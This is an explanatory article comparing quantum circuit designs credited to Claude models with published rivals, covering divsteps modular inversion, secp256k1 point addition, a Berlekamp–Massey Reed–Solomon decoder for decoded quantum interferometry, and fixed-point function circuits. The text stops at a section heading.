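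A shorter record of past steps helps only if it lowers the peak number of qubits in use. It won't if another part of the circuit needs more qubits at a different time.

A partial record is harder to store than a full one. In a full record, the bit from step 200 always goes into qubit 200. In a partial record, step 200 may need a bit for some inputs but not others. The circuit can't allocate a qubit only for the inputs that need one, because the input may be in superposition. Leaving qubit 200 empty for some inputs doesn't reduce the number of qubits.

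One general solution is to treat the record as a stack. When a step needs to store a bit, the circuit shifts the existing entries by one place and puts the new bit at the front. Otherwise, the entries stay where they are. When the circuit runs in reverse, it must remove a bit at each step that added one, so whether a step adds a bit has to depend on numbers the circuit still holds when it undoes that step.

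Suppose 300 positions were enough for a 533-step calculation. The stack would then save 233 qubits compared with a full list. A controlled shift of 300 bits takes about 300 Toffolis, so shifting at every step would take about 160,000, and undoing the shifts would take as many again. That is about 1,400 Toffolis per saved qubit, well below 4,300, although the estimate for this hypothetical design leaves out the gates that decide whether a bit belongs in the record. 林's account doesn't say whether Claude's circuit arranges its record this way.

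Shortening a record may not always improve the tradeoff between qubits and gates. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) considers inversion records in circuits for the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. It concludes that compression can remove at most 9% of such a record, and that compressing or recomputing the record leaves the product of qubits and Toffolis flat, because the extra gates cancel out the benefit of the saved qubits. The conclusion rests on a bound argument rather than a finished circuit.

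This need not contradict the improvement that Gu and colleagues report. They credit the new architecture with making divsteps viable, and divsteps has other advantages, such as avoiding a long comparison in every round. Even if shortening the record leaves the cost product roughly unchanged for a given algorithm, it could still help by making a better algorithm practical. Separating the two effects would require comparing two versions of the same divsteps circuit, one with a full record and one with a partial record.

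### What the Lean proof covers

If a faulty recovery formula gives the wrong branch, the circuit fails to clear a flag, and the leftover bit can spoil interference even when the inverse is correct. If the circuit also uses the formula to undo the step, it may go back to the wrong numbers, and every earlier step it recovers will then be wrong too.

Small error rates would also add up. If each recovery failed on one input in a million, at least one of the 533 recoveries would fail on about 0.05% of inputs, but the point-addition task allows failures in only 0.02% of its tests. A formula that is always right removes this source of failure, so the designer can use the allowance elsewhere.

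According to 林, the Lean proof has two parts. One concerns branch recovery and proves, for every input the theorem covers, the mathematical results that let the circuit infer past branches from later numbers.

The other part shows that 590 steps are always enough. Reversibility alone doesn't guarantee this, because a circuit could undo every step and still give a wrong answer if it stopped before g reached 0. The worst-case guarantee covers only the full 590-step calculation. The published circuit deliberately stops after 533 steps, so its reliability depends on how rarely an input needs more.

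The number 590 suggests that the proof concerns a later refinement of divsteps in which δ starts at 1/2 instead of 1. This reduces the number of steps by about a fifth. Because δ is now always halfway between two whole numbers, it is never exactly 1, the case that had two possible predecessors. A new δ of 3/2 or more can come only from a halve step, while a new δ of 1/2 or less can come from any of the three steps. The u-based test for swaps still works because it doesn't depend on δ.

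The proof does not cover the complete quantum circuit, as 林 and the documentation both note. A Python program turns the formula into a circuit by placing thousands or millions of gates, and it could contain mistakes that the theorem doesn't rule out. For example, it might read the wrong bit of a number, give a register too few qubits to hold its largest value, or omit a sign correction after measuring a temporary qubit. The evidence against such mistakes comes from the evaluator's tests.

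The Lean proof doesn't cover the resource counts either. It shows that the circuit can recover a branch, but not how many Toffolis this takes or that the partial record keeps the peak at 935 qubits. Those figures also come from the evaluator.

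## What the inversion trick saves in elliptic-curve point addition

Modular inversion is the hardest part of elliptic-curve point addition. Claude's circuit for point addition uses 935 qubits and 4,006,673 Toffolis. Several of the circuits that other teams published for the same task in 2026 have a lower product of qubit count and Toffoli count.

### Adding two points

An elliptic curve over a prime field consists of the pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 3 modulo a prime p, plus one extra point that serves as zero. To add two points with different x-coordinates, one first finds the slope of the line through them:

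λ = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

The sum is then the point with x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁.

With p = 7, for example, (2, 2) and (5, 3) both lie on y² = x³ + 3. The slope is 1/3, which equals 5 because 5 is the inverse of 3 modulo 7. The formulas give x₃ = 25 − 2 − 5 = 18, which reduces to 4 modulo 7, and y₃ = 5 × (2 − 4) − 2 = −12, which reduces to 2. The sum is (4, 2).

Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of working out how many times someone has added a point to itself, a number called the discrete logarithm. Shor's quantum algorithm finds this number by repeating point addition. Several recent designs for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, perform 28 point additions.

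Each time, the circuit adds a point from a precomputed table to a running total and overwrites the old total with the new one to save space. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. Here they are for the example above, with (2, 2) as the table's point, (5, 3) as the running total and all arithmetic modulo 7.

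| Step | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the table's point from the total | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Divide Y by X to get the slope | 3 | 1/3 ≡ 5 |
| Add 3x₁ to X and subtract Y² | 3 + 6 − 25 ≡ 5 | 5 |
| Multiply Y by X | 5 | 5 × 5 ≡ 4 |
| Replace X with x₁ − X and Y with Y − y₁ | 2 − 5 ≡ 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

When the circuit multiplies Y by X, it overwrites the old Y with the product. In reverse, that operation is a division, so it needs the same machinery as the division that produced the slope. In one of Long and colleagues' circuits, the division and this multiplication together take about 86% of the 1.59 million Toffolis. Table lookups take 10.5%, and squaring the slope takes 3.5%.

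### Where the 17-fold figure comes from

*Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that needs only 835 qubits, 579 of them for inversion. However, it takes about 1,051n² Toffolis for an n-bit prime, or 69 million for 256 bits. Claude's circuit uses 12% more qubits and one-seventeenth as many Toffolis, which matches the reported figures.

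Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives two circuits that use more qubits and far fewer gates.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffolis per addition | Cost product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 69 million | 57.5 billion |
| Claude's 935-qubit version | 935 | 4.0 million | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 2.9 billion |
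| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

The claim in the headline of Antipov's article, that Claude made breaking cryptography 17 times cheaper, holds only in comparison with Luo and colleagues' circuit. Compared with Schrottenloher's 1,446-qubit circuit, Claude's has 35% fewer qubits but more than twice as many Toffoli gates, so the product of the two counts is 39% higher.

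Luo and colleagues' inversion is correct for every input, whereas Claude's circuit may fail on a few, which complicates these comparisons. This difference probably explains little of the 17-fold gap, since stopping after 533 steps instead of 590 removes only about a tenth of the steps.

The more important difference is that Schrottenloher's figures in the table depend on the prime used by secp256k1. That prime, p = 2²⁵⁶ − 4,294,968,273, is so close to a power of two that reducing numbers modulo p takes few gates. Schrottenloher's versions for any 256-bit prime need 3.6 million and 2.8 million Toffolis. Multiplying these by their qubit counts gives 4.3 billion and 4.1 billion, both higher than Claude's product. Gu and colleagues describe their architecture as a method for prime fields in general. If the 935-qubit circuit makes no use of a special prime, its product is lower than those of Schrottenloher's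 general versions.

### How the rival circuits keep track of their steps

Claude's circuit computes some of its past branches from the numbers it still holds. Competing circuits solve the same problem in other ways.

Luo and colleagues store two numbers in one register. In Euclid's algorithm, the remainders shrink while the coefficients grow, so the coefficients can use the bits that the remainders free up. The border between them depends on the input, which may be in superposition, so the circuit has to store the border's position and its gates have to work for every possible position, which takes many Toffolis. In return, an inversion leaves little extra data. One 256-qubit register holds the inverse, another is blank, and everything else the circuit needs for the backward run fits in 67 qubits.

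Writing y/x into the blank register causes another shortage of space, because the circuit then has no empty register for running the inversion backward. But y is now redundant, because it equals x times y/x. The circuit measures y away to free its register, then later rebuilds it briefly to correct the sign.

Schrottenloher uses *record-and-replay*, a method that other researchers had applied to polynomials. In the record phase, the circuit runs a version of Euclid's algorithm on p and x and logs each decision. In each round, if the second number is odd, the circuit swaps the two numbers if the second is smaller, then subtracts the first from the second. Whether or not it subtracted, it then halves the second number. In the replay phase, the circuit applies the logged decisions to a new pair, which starts at 0 and 1. The two phases find the inverse of 3 modulo 7 as follows.

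| Round | Logged decision | Pair in the record phase | Pair in the replay phase (modulo 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 7, 3 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | Swap, subtract, halve | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | Halve | 3, 1 | 1, 5 |
| 3 | Swap, subtract, halve | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | Subtract, halve | 1, 0 | 5, 0 |

Half of 3 is 5 here, because 2 × 5 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The replay ends with the inverse, 5, in the first position. If it starts with 0 and y instead, it ends with y/3, so the circuit gets the slope without a separate multiplication. Replaying the log backward multiplies by 3, which performs the other step in point addition that takes a lot of computation.

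This method saves space because the circuit never holds the numbers in Euclid's algorithm and the full coefficients at the same time. But the log has to stay in memory during the replay, along with two 256-bit numbers. In Schrottenloher's most compact arrangement, the log takes at least 2.12n qubits, or about 543 for a 256-bit prime.

Long and colleagues worked on shortening the log and simplifying each round. Their circuits come from ECDSA.Fail, a public contest in which people and AI agents try to lower the cost product of point addition on secp256k1. Their *Jump-2* circuit can halve a number twice in one round. Each round then has five possible outcomes, which would take three bits to record separately. Three rounds together have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible outcomes, which fit in seven bits instead of nine, so the log for all 261 rounds occupies 609 qubits.

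Their other design, *ping-pong*, keeps both numbers odd and updates them in turn. Each round adds or subtracts the other number, whichever gives twice an odd number, and halves the result. Starting from 7 and 3, the pairs are (7, 5), (1, 5), (1, 3), (−1, 3) and (−1, 1). Like divsteps, ping-pong avoids long comparisons, because the choice depends only on the lowest two bits of each number. It logs one bit per round but runs 704 rounds, so its log is longer than Jump-2's. In a test where both circuits used the same squaring method, switching from Jump-2 to ping-pong saved about 340,000 Toffolis and added 171 qubits.

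A divsteps circuit that replayed a full 533-bit record on two 256-bit numbers would need at least 1,045 qubits, not counting workspace. Claude's entire circuit uses 935, at least 110 fewer, which gives a rough idea of what branch recovery saves.

### The trade-off frontier

A circuit is on the *trade-off frontier* if no other circuit matches or beats it in both space and time. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* concludes that elliptic-curve discrete logarithms have no single design that is best in both, only such a frontier. Here is part of one, based on raw qubit and Toffoli counts. Schrottenloher's two circuits are not on it because Jump-2 has fewer qubits and fewer Toffolis than either.

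| Circuit | Qubits | Toffolis | Toffolis saved per extra qubit, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 69 million | |
| Claude's 935-qubit version | 935 | 4.0 million | About 650,000 |
| Jump-2 | 1,151 | 1.30 million | About 12,500 |
| Ping-pong | 1,321 | 0.95 million | About 2,000 |

The first hundred extra qubits remove 94% of the gates, and each further qubit saves much less, so a single improvement factor would be misleading. Claude's circuit has 17 times fewer Toffolis than the circuit above it in the table and three times more than the one below. Claude's own designs also cover a range of qubit and gate counts.

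Ping-pong does far better on the researchers' score, the product of qubits and Toffolis, at about 1.3 billion, roughly a third of Claude's. Some of that advantage comes from tolerating more errors. A version of ping-pong that includes the table lookup failed on 39 of 100,000 test inputs, about twice the rate that Claude's task allows. But a more careful version, with 1,392 qubits and 1.25 million Toffolis, had no failures in 100,000 tests, and its score of 1.7 billion is still less than half of Claude's. Both versions use secp256k1's special prime. Long and colleagues avoid claiming that their design is outright better than earlier ones, because teams count gates and test circuits differently. In their circuits, counting every gate instead of only those that run changes the total by about 5%, too little to close the gap with Claude's.

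Claude's circuit has a better case on compactness, since it uses fewer than 1,000 qubits without needing tens of millions of gates. But on October 14, 2026, the day before Gu and colleagues released their paper, Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, reported an 893-qubit circuit that stays within Google's published limit on Toffolis. Google had announced two circuits earlier in the year, one with 1,175 qubits and at most 2.7 million Toffolis and one with 1,425 qubits and at most 2.1 million. It kept the designs secret but published a cryptographic proof that they exist. Both limits are well below the 4.0 million Toffolis in Claude's 935-qubit version, so for secp256k1 the 893-qubit circuit would use fewer qubits and fewer Toffolis, and Claude's would no longer be on the frontier. For a general prime, Claude's circuit could still be on it.

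Designs have kept improving since. In late November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* presented a version of Shor's algorithm that splits the work into 102 shorter runs and uses a point-addition circuit from the ECDSA.Fail contest. Each run needs 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million Toffolis for 15 additions, or about 0.8 million Toffolis per addition, including lookups. Multiplying qubits by Toffolis per addition gives roughly 1 billion, about a quarter of the figure for Claude's circuit, though the newer design doesn't use fewer qubits.

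### From logical counts to a machine

These logical counts leave out error correction, chip layout and running time, but they can be used to estimate how much error correction a run needs. As *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* explains, the chance of an error per logical qubit per Toffoli has to stay well below one divided by the number of qubits times the number of Toffolis in the whole run. With Schrottenloher's allowance for table lookups, 28 additions using Claude's circuit would take about 118 million Toffolis on 951 qubits, so the error rate would have to be well below one in 112 billion.

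Running time depends on the hardware as well as the circuit. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* estimates that a design with 1,462 logical qubits and 58 million Toffolis would need about 29,600 physical qubits and one hour. At the same pace per Toffoli, Claude's circuit would take about two hours and Luo and colleagues' about 34 hours. The estimate assumes that a physical qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, models a machine with 20,000 qubits that would break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption in under 26 days. That machine would use about a third fewer qubits than the cat-qubit design but could take hundreds of times longer.

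Going from Google's 1,175 logical qubits to 893 is a 24% cut, but the machine doesn't shrink in proportion, because some physical qubits produce magic states or move data around the chip. The saving in physical qubits depends on what share of them do those jobs.

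## The Reed–Solomon decoder: replacing Euclid's algorithm with Berlekamp–Massey

Claude's 12-fold saving in the Reed–Solomon decoder began with the switch from a polynomial version of Euclid's algorithm to Berlekamp–Massey. Other researchers had already proposed Berlekamp–Massey for the same job in 2024, so the saving also depends on Claude's further changes to the circuit.

### Why an optimization algorithm needs a decoder

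The decoder is part of decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), a quantum algorithm for optimization introduced in *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2024). One problem DQI can tackle is optimal polynomial intersection, in which each of many points has a list of acceptable values and the goal is to find a polynomial that takes an acceptable value at as many points as possible.

Khattar, Shutty and colleagues (2025) worked out a full circuit for this problem in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*. Their main example has 4,095 points and polynomials with 70 coefficients. The points, coefficients and values belong to a finite field with 4,096 elements, each written as 12 bits. Each point has 2,016 acceptable values, so a random polynomial takes an acceptable value at about 49% of the points. DQI can reach 58% in about 17 runs, while the best classical attack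 they know would take more than 10²³ trials. They describe the problem as essentially contrived, and they don't rule out a better classical method.

DQI uses four stages to prepare a superposition in which better polynomials have larger weights, so that a measurement is likely to produce a good one.

1. The circuit prepares a superposition of error patterns. Each pattern assigns a field element to every point, and at most 35 of those elements are nonzero.
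2. From each pattern, it computes 70 numbers called *syndromes*.
3. It clears the error pattern and keeps only the syndromes.
4. A quantum Fourier transform turns the superposition of syndromes into a superposition of polynomials.

Stage 3 uses the decoder to recompute the error pattern from the syndromes, which is the only way to clear it from memory. If the pattern stayed there, it would spoil the interference in stage 4. A phone solves the same problem for a single set of syndromes when it reads a damaged QR code, which uses a Reed–Solomon code. The quantum circuit has to solve it for a superposition of syndrome sets.

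Holding a whole error pattern would take 4,095 × 12 = 49,140 qubits. Khattar and colleagues avoid this by generating one error at a time, adding its contribution to the syndromes, and then erasing that error by measurement. As with any measurement-based uncomputation, this can leave wrong signs. The decoder then recomputes the errors one by one so that the circuit can correct the signs.

### From syndromes to errors

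A small example in arithmetic modulo 7 shows how the decoding works. It has six positions, numbered 1 to 6, and four syndromes, which are enough to find up to two errors. An error of size e at position y adds e to the first syndrome, ey to the second, ey² to the third and ey³ to the fourth. An error of size 3 at position 2 therefore adds 3, 6, 12 and 24, which reduce to 3, 6, 5 and 3.

The decoder receives only those four numbers. Each is twice the one before, modulo 7, which shows that the error is at position 2. Decoders write this recurrence as a polynomial called the *error locator*. Here it is 1 − 2z, meaning that each syndrome minus twice the previous one is 0. If there are errors at positions 1 and 3, the locator is (1 − z)(1 − 3z) = 1 − 4z + 3z², meaning that each syndrome minus 4 times the previous one plus 3 times the one before that is 0.

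To find the errors, the decoder evaluates the locator at 1/y for every position y. The result is 0 exactly where there is an error. Here, 1 − 2z is 0 at z = 4, and 4 is the inverse of 2, so the error is at position 2.

The decoder computes the sizes of the errors from another polynomial, the *error evaluator*. To get it, the decoder multiplies the locator by the syndrome polynomial, which is 3 + 6z + 5z² + 3z³ in the example, and drops all terms in z⁴ and above. This leaves only 3, the size of the error. With more errors, the decoder has to evaluate the error evaluator at each error position and do a division.

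In the 4,096-element field, a quantum circuit can add two elements, or multiply an element by a fixed constant, using only CNOTs. The positions are fixed constants, so a circuit that holds the locator's coefficients can evaluate the locator at all 4,095 of them without Toffolis. But multiplying two elements that both depend on the input takes 51 Toffolis.

### Two ways to find the locator

Euclid's algorithm finds the locator by dividing polynomials until the remainder's highest power of z is below 2, the maximum number of errors. In the example, dividing z⁴ by the syndrome polynomial gives a quotient of 5z + 1 and a remainder of 4, so the algorithm stops after one division. The locator is then the quotient, rescaled so that its constant term is 1. Here the constant term is already 1, so the locator is 1 + 5z, which equals 1 − 2z modulo 7. If more divisions are necessary, the algorithm combines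 the quotients.

The number of divisions, and the length of each one, depend on the errors.

| Errors | Syndromes | Quotients in Euclid's algorithm | Steps in Berlekamp–Massey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 3 at position 2 | 3, 6, 5, 3 | 5z + 1 | 4 |
| Size 1 at positions 1 and 2 | 2, 3, 5, 2 | 4z + 4, then 3z + 3 | 4 |
| Size 1 at positions 1 and 3 | 2, 4, 3, 0 | 5z² + 5z + 4 | 4 |

Berlekamp–Massey takes one step per syndrome, whatever the errors are. It keeps a candidate for the locator and uses it to predict the next syndrome. The actual syndrome minus the prediction is the *discrepancy*. If the discrepancy is 0, the candidate stays the same. Otherwise, the algorithm corrects the candidate to fit every syndrome so far.

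| Step | Syndrome | Prediction | Discrepancy | New candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 − 3z |
| 2 | 6 | 3 × 3 ≡ 2 | 4 | 1 − 2z |
| 3 | 5 | 2 × 6 ≡ 5 | 0 | 1 − 2z |
| 4 | 3 | 2 × 5 ≡ 3 | 0 | 1 − 2z |

To correct the current candidate, the algorithm uses the candidate it had just before the recurrence last became longer. It multiplies that earlier candidate by z once for each step since then, scales it by a multiplier, and subtracts the result from the current candidate. The multiplier is the current discrepancy divided by the discrepancy at the step where the recurrence last became longer. At the start, the earlier candidate and its discrepancy are both 1.

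In step 2, the earlier candidate is 1 and the multiplier is 4/3, which equals 6 modulo 7. The new candidate is therefore 1 − 3z − 6z = 1 − 9z, which reduces to 1 − 2z.

### Why a fixed schedule suits a quantum circuit

Coding theorists have long known that Euclid's algorithm and Berlekamp–Massey are closely related, but the two algorithms lead to very different circuits. When Euclid's algorithm runs on a superposition, one part may still be on its first division while another has started its second. Khattar and colleagues handle this with a counter that controls what each cycle does, so every cycle includes the gates for every possible operation. Long division also shifts a polynomial until its leading term lines up, which takes Toffoli gates because the shift distance depends on the data.

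The complete DQI circuit has 5.72 million Toffolis. Its 58,215 multiplications of two variable elements use 51 Toffolis each, or 2.97 million in total. The remaining 2.75 million go to other operations, including the controlled swaps and additions that keep the divisions synchronized.

In Berlekamp–Massey, the earlier candidate shifts by one place at every step, regardless of the data. This shift takes no gates because the designer can relabel the qubits instead. The algorithm takes 70 steps, one for each syndrome, while the synchronized version of Euclid's algorithm takes about 210 cycles for the same job.

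A fixed schedule wasn't the only attraction, though, because Euclid's algorithm has fixed-schedule versions too. One is the polynomial form of divsteps, and Khattar and colleagues designed a circuit for it. It needs only a third as many multiplications to find the locator as their synchronized circuit does. But it produces a record of the steps, which they call a *Dialog*, instead of the locator's coefficients. (Schrottenloher's record-and-replay circuits apply the same idea to whole numbers.)

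To evaluate the locator at one position, the circuit has to replay the record, which involves multiplying variable elements. Doing this for all 4,095 positions would take about 573,000 multiplications, or 29 million Toffolis, so Khattar and colleagues used the slower, synchronized version for their final estimates.

Berlekamp–Massey avoids this dilemma. It has a fixed schedule, and it also produces the coefficients themselves, so the evaluations still need only CNOTs.

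### What the circuit still has to undo

Even with a fixed schedule, some choices still depend on the data, as the case with errors at positions 1 and 3 shows.

| Step | Syndrome | Discrepancy | Multiplier | New candidate | Earlier candidate, shifted for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 − 2z | z |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 2z | z² |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2z − z² | z − 2z² |
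| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 − 4z + 3z² | z² − 2z³ |

A step makes the recurrence longer when the discrepancy isn't 0 and the recurrence reaches back over fewer syndromes than half the step number, as in steps 1 and 3. The old candidate then becomes the new "earlier candidate," so the circuit has to use a flag to control a swap of two polynomials. A discrepancy of 0 needs no special treatment, because the circuit can apply the usual correction with a multiplier of 0.

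Each step therefore leaves behind a discrepancy, a multiplier and perhaps a flag, which the circuit has to clear. The simplest solution is to keep all the discrepancies and run the calculation backward at the end. For 70 syndromes of 12 bits each, that record takes 840 qubits. The syndromes take another 840, and the two candidates together take up to 840 more, for a total of up to 2,520. The entire circuit of Khattar and colleagues uses only 1,885 qubits, so a Berlekamp–Massey circuit that kept the full record would need more qubits than theirs, however many Toffolis it saved.

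As with the history of divsteps, the record adds no information. The discrepancies 2, 0, 2 and 4 are enough to reconstruct the syndromes 2, 4, 3 and 0, and the circuit still holds the syndromes. The difficulty is clearing each discrepancy soon after its step without a long calculation.

Some elementary properties of the algorithm show how that could work, although Claude's circuit may use different ones. The flag is easy to clear with a single CNOT, because the shifted earlier candidate has a z term with coefficient 1 after a step that makes the recurrence longer and no z term after any other step. In the table, the coefficients are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

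The multiplier can also be easy to recover. In step 4, the circuit subtracts 2z times the earlier candidate, 1 − 2z. The previous step changed only the z² term, so before the subtraction the current candidate and the earlier one had the same z coefficient, −2. Afterward, the current candidate's z coefficient is −4, and subtracting it from the earlier candidate's −2 gives the multiplier, 2. In the 4,096-element field, subtracting two coefficients takes only CNOTs, so the circuit can clear the multiplier without a Toffoli. It can then clear the discrepancy, which is the multiplier times a number the circuit still holds.

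When a step lengthens the recurrence, the z² coefficients usually give the multiplier in the same way. In step 3, the coefficient goes from 0 to −1, and the multiplier is 1.

This shortcut depends on the usual pattern, in which the recurrence becomes longer at every other step. A discrepancy of 0 at a step where the recurrence would normally grow breaks the pattern. If discrepancies behave like random 12-bit numbers, that happens about once in 4,096 opportunities. It also happens whenever there are fewer errors than the maximum, as in the first example, where the recurrence was already correct at step 3 and so didn't grow. A circuit needs a way to handle these cases, which is consistent with Antipov's report that Claude's circuit reserves 19 qubits for a single exceptional value.

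### Where the 12-fold saving comes from

The baseline is probably the synchronized Euclid circuit of Khattar and colleagues, a published DQI decoder that matches Antipov's description of the earlier design. If Gu and colleagues used the same 70-coefficient example, the part that became 12 times smaller went from at most 5.72 million Toffolis, the count for the whole circuit, to at most about 480,000. The decoder is also one of the seven tasks that now use fewer qubits, so Claude must have found a way to do without most of the record.

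*Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* had already included an optimized reversible version of Berlekamp–Massey, with estimates of its Toffoli and qubit counts. It identified the search for the shortest recurrence as the most resource-intensive step in the decoder. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (2026) treats the decoder as a routine component and cites Berlekamp's and Massey's work from 1968 and 1969 for it. Khattar and colleagues mention Berlekamp–Massey several times as an alternative to Euclid's algorithm, but a version of their paper from November 2026, a month after Gu and colleagues released theirs, still uses Euclid's.

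Antipov attributes the 12-fold reduction to the switch to Berlekamp–Massey and to later changes, without giving separate figures. Counting multiplications gives a rough idea of how much the switch could have contributed. At step k, the recurrence involves at most k earlier syndromes, up to a limit of 35. Computing the discrepancy and correcting the candidate each take at most one multiplication per coefficient, so 70 steps take at most about 3,700. The error evaluator adds about 600, for a total of about 4,300. Khattar and colleagues' synchronized circuit takes about 14,700, or 3.4 times as many.

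If only multiplications mattered, the other changes would have to contribute a further factor of about 3.5. But the switch also removes most of the controlled shifts and the circuitry for synchronizing divisions, so it probably contributes more than a factor of 3.4. However, the estimate omits the gates needed to clear the discrepancies, and clearing them inefficiently could cancel much of the gain. The 2024 paper warned that the overhead of making Berlekamp–Massey reversible might undermine DQI's efficiency.

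Comparing Claude's circuit with the 2024 design on the same task would be a fairer test of Claude's contribution. The counts in the two papers aren't directly comparable because the 2024 design works modulo a prime, where additions and multiplications by constants also need Toffolis. Khattar and colleagues moved to the 4,096-element field to avoid those Toffolis, and a Berlekamp–Massey circuit in that field also benefits. The decoding algorithm and the number system were therefore both already known. Claude added a way to run the algorithm reversibly in that field with fewer qubits than the Euclid circuit needs.

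The saving in Toffolis would make DQI less than 12 times faster. Khattar and colleagues estimate that their example would take about six hours on a machine with 800,000 physical qubits. Their circuit performs 687,564 operations that need no Toffolis, such as multiplying by a constant. Each is about eight times faster than multiplying two variable elements, but together they take up about 60% of the estimated time for field arithmetic. Most of them are used to compute the syndromes and check every position for errors, which the circuit has to do whichever algorithm finds the locator.

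## Numerical functions and the remaining tasks

The largest reported gains among the eight tasks that Gu and colleagues set came from two circuits that evaluate smooth functions. According to press reports, the cost product fell 39-fold for a Gaussian, a bell-shaped function used in chemistry simulation, and 32-fold for an angle in the HHL algorithm, which solves linear equations. These circuits need only be accurate to within a tolerance, unlike those for inversion and decoding, which have exact answers, so the designer also chooses how to approximate the function.

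### Fixed-point numbers

A fixed-point circuit stores a number as a whole number of small units. With 8 bits after the binary point, the unit is 1/256, and 0.3 becomes 77 units, or about 0.3008. Adding two such numbers is ordinary whole-number addition. Most laptop software uses floating point, which lets the binary point move. A quantum circuit using floating point would need Toffolis to align the numbers before each addition, because the shift depends on the data.

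Multiplication takes the most gates. The schoolbook method multiplies two 32-bit numbers using 32 additions, each controlled by one bit, for a total of about 2,000 Toffolis.

Using more bits reduces errors but takes more gates. Sharma and Lau built a conventional fixed-point circuit for their autocallable contract at several precisions. With 24 bits after the binary point, 976 of 100,000 test results were outside the tolerance, and with 26 bits, none were. Going to 28 raised the cost product by about 4% with no further benefit in that test.

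### Tables, polynomials and iteration

The simplest way to evaluate a function is to look up the answer in a table. A standard lookup takes roughly one Toffoli gate per entry, so a table covering every 21-bit input would take about 2 million gates.

A more common method splits the input range into pieces and uses a different polynomial on each. The circuit looks up the coefficients in a small table and evaluates the polynomial by Horner's rule, which rewrites a + bx + cx² + dx³ as a + x(b + x(c + dx)) and so takes three multiplications. *A Constraint-Preserving Preconditioned Quantum Solver* (2026), for example, divides the range into octaves, each twice as long as the one before, splits every octave into eight parts, and evaluates a polynomial on each part.

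Using more pieces allows simpler polynomials. The table below gives estimates for e^(−x²), with x between 0 and about 4, pieces of equal length and a maximum error of one in 10 million. The estimates assume 500 Toffolis per multiplication and one per lookup-table entry.

| Highest power of x | Pieces | Multiplications | Toffolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 4,500 | 1 | About 5,000 |
| 2 | About 240 | 2 | About 1,240 |
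| 3 | About 57 | 3 | About 1,560 |
| 5 | About 13 | 5 | About 2,510 |

A quadratic is the best choice here. Shorter pieces also make the multiplications smaller, because the circuit multiplies only by the position within a piece, which has fewer bits than x.

The third method is iteration, which repeatedly improves a guess. To find 1/√a, Newton's method replaces a guess y with y(3 − ay²)/2. For a = 2, a guess of 0.7 becomes 0.707 and then 0.70710676, close to the true value of 0.70710678. Accuracy improves quickly, but each round takes three multiplications, and a reversible circuit has to keep the earlier guesses or use extra gates to clear them.

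### The Gaussian

Chemists often describe electron orbitals as sums of Gaussians. The Gaussian e^(−x²) has the same value at x and −x, so a circuit can ignore the sign and halve its table. Beyond about x = 4, the function is less than one ten-millionth, so the circuit can return zero.

These shortcuts alone wouldn't explain a 39-fold reduction. In the quadratic design above, which uses about 1,480 Toffolis, ignoring the sign removes 240 table entries, a saving of 16%. The rest would have to come from larger changes, such as a better balance between table and arithmetic, narrower multiplications or less workspace, or from a baseline that was far from the best available. The press figure comes without a derivation, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

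### The angle in the HHL algorithm

The HHL algorithm, named after Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd, solves systems of linear equations. It splits the right-hand side into parts that the matrix only stretches, and divides each part by its stretch factor, or eigenvalue. To divide by an eigenvalue X, it rotates a spare qubit by arcsin(C/X), where C is a constant, so that the value 1 has an amplitude of C/X. If measuring the qubit gives 1, the parts are left in the right proportions.

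For the equations 2x = 1 and 4y = 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 4. With C = 1, the angles are arcsin(1/2) = 30° and arcsin(1/4) ≈ 14.5°. The weights are 1/2 and 1/4, which are the solutions for x and y.

In Gu and colleagues' task, X is a whole number from 65,536 to 2,097,151 and C is 32,768. The circuit has to compute the angle to within one ten-millionth of a radian and add it to a 33-bit register. For comparison, Sharma and Lau reconstructed the earlier circuit, which uses a piecewise-polynomial method that Häner, Roetteler and Svore published in 2018. They also designed their own circuit with help from Claude Opus 5.5.

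| Circuit | Toffolis | Qubits | Cost product | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 2018 design | 14,922 | 323 | 4,819,806 | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,348 | 115 | 155,020 | 31-fold |
| Sharma and Lau | 1,057 | 126 | 133,182 | 36-fold |

These counts give a reduction of 31-fold for Mythos 5, slightly less than the press figure of 32. Toffolis fell 11-fold and qubits 2.8-fold.

The counts also rule out some designs. The whole Mythos 5 circuit has fewer Toffolis than one schoolbook multiplication of two 32-bit numbers, so it must use much smaller multiplications or none at all. The input and the angle take up 54 of its 115 qubits, leaving 61 for everything else, compared with 269 in the reconstructed baseline. Those 61 qubits are too few to hold two more numbers as long as the angle.

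### How a circuit can do this with about 1,000 Toffolis

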